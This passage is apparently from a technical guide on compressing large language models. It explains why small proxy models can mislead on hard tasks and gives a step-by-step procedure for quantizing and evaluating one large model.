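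Finally, the small model may be unable to do the tasks that matter. In Cheng and colleagues' pruning tests on models of 1B to 4B, accuracy was 3% or lower in 17 of 36 cases, so it could hardly fall further if the model were damaged more. Loss can still change when accuracy is that low, but the QuIP# results show that it may not reflect a serious drop in a larger model. This problem is well demonstrated and affects any use of a small model as a stand-in on hard tasks.

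### Testing one large model

A team that has to compress one large model can use small models to save time, but should make the final choice on the model itself. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Choose the tests and the largest acceptable loss in advance. Include real tasks with written answers and inputs of realistic length. Leave out tests on which the original model scores close to chance.
2. Test the original model with the same prompts, software and chips that will run the compressed copy. Repeat some tests to see how much the scores vary by chance. If the 16-bit model is too large for one machine, spread it over several, or use a good 8-bit version as the next-best baseline.
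3. Run the whole process on a small model from the same family to find faults in the software. Don't reject a method because of its quality there, especially below 4 bits.
4. Compress the large model to 4-bit weights with at least two different methods, using small groups and leaving activations at 16 bits. Check benchmark scores as well as loss.
5. If the model must be smaller, remove bits in small steps and stop before the loss rises steeply. *BitShare* could predict most of a model's curve from a single run, with the slope taken from other models and a typical error of 5% in perplexity. Such an estimate can suggest which setting to try next.
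6. If the loss is too high, change one thing at a time. Start with better calibration text, then give more bits to the most sensitive layers or experts. If activations are the problem, try smoothing or rotation. Leave retraining until last.
7. Test the chosen copy on questions that played no part in choosing it, and count how many answers changed. Compare it with a smaller uncompressed model that needs the same amount of memory.
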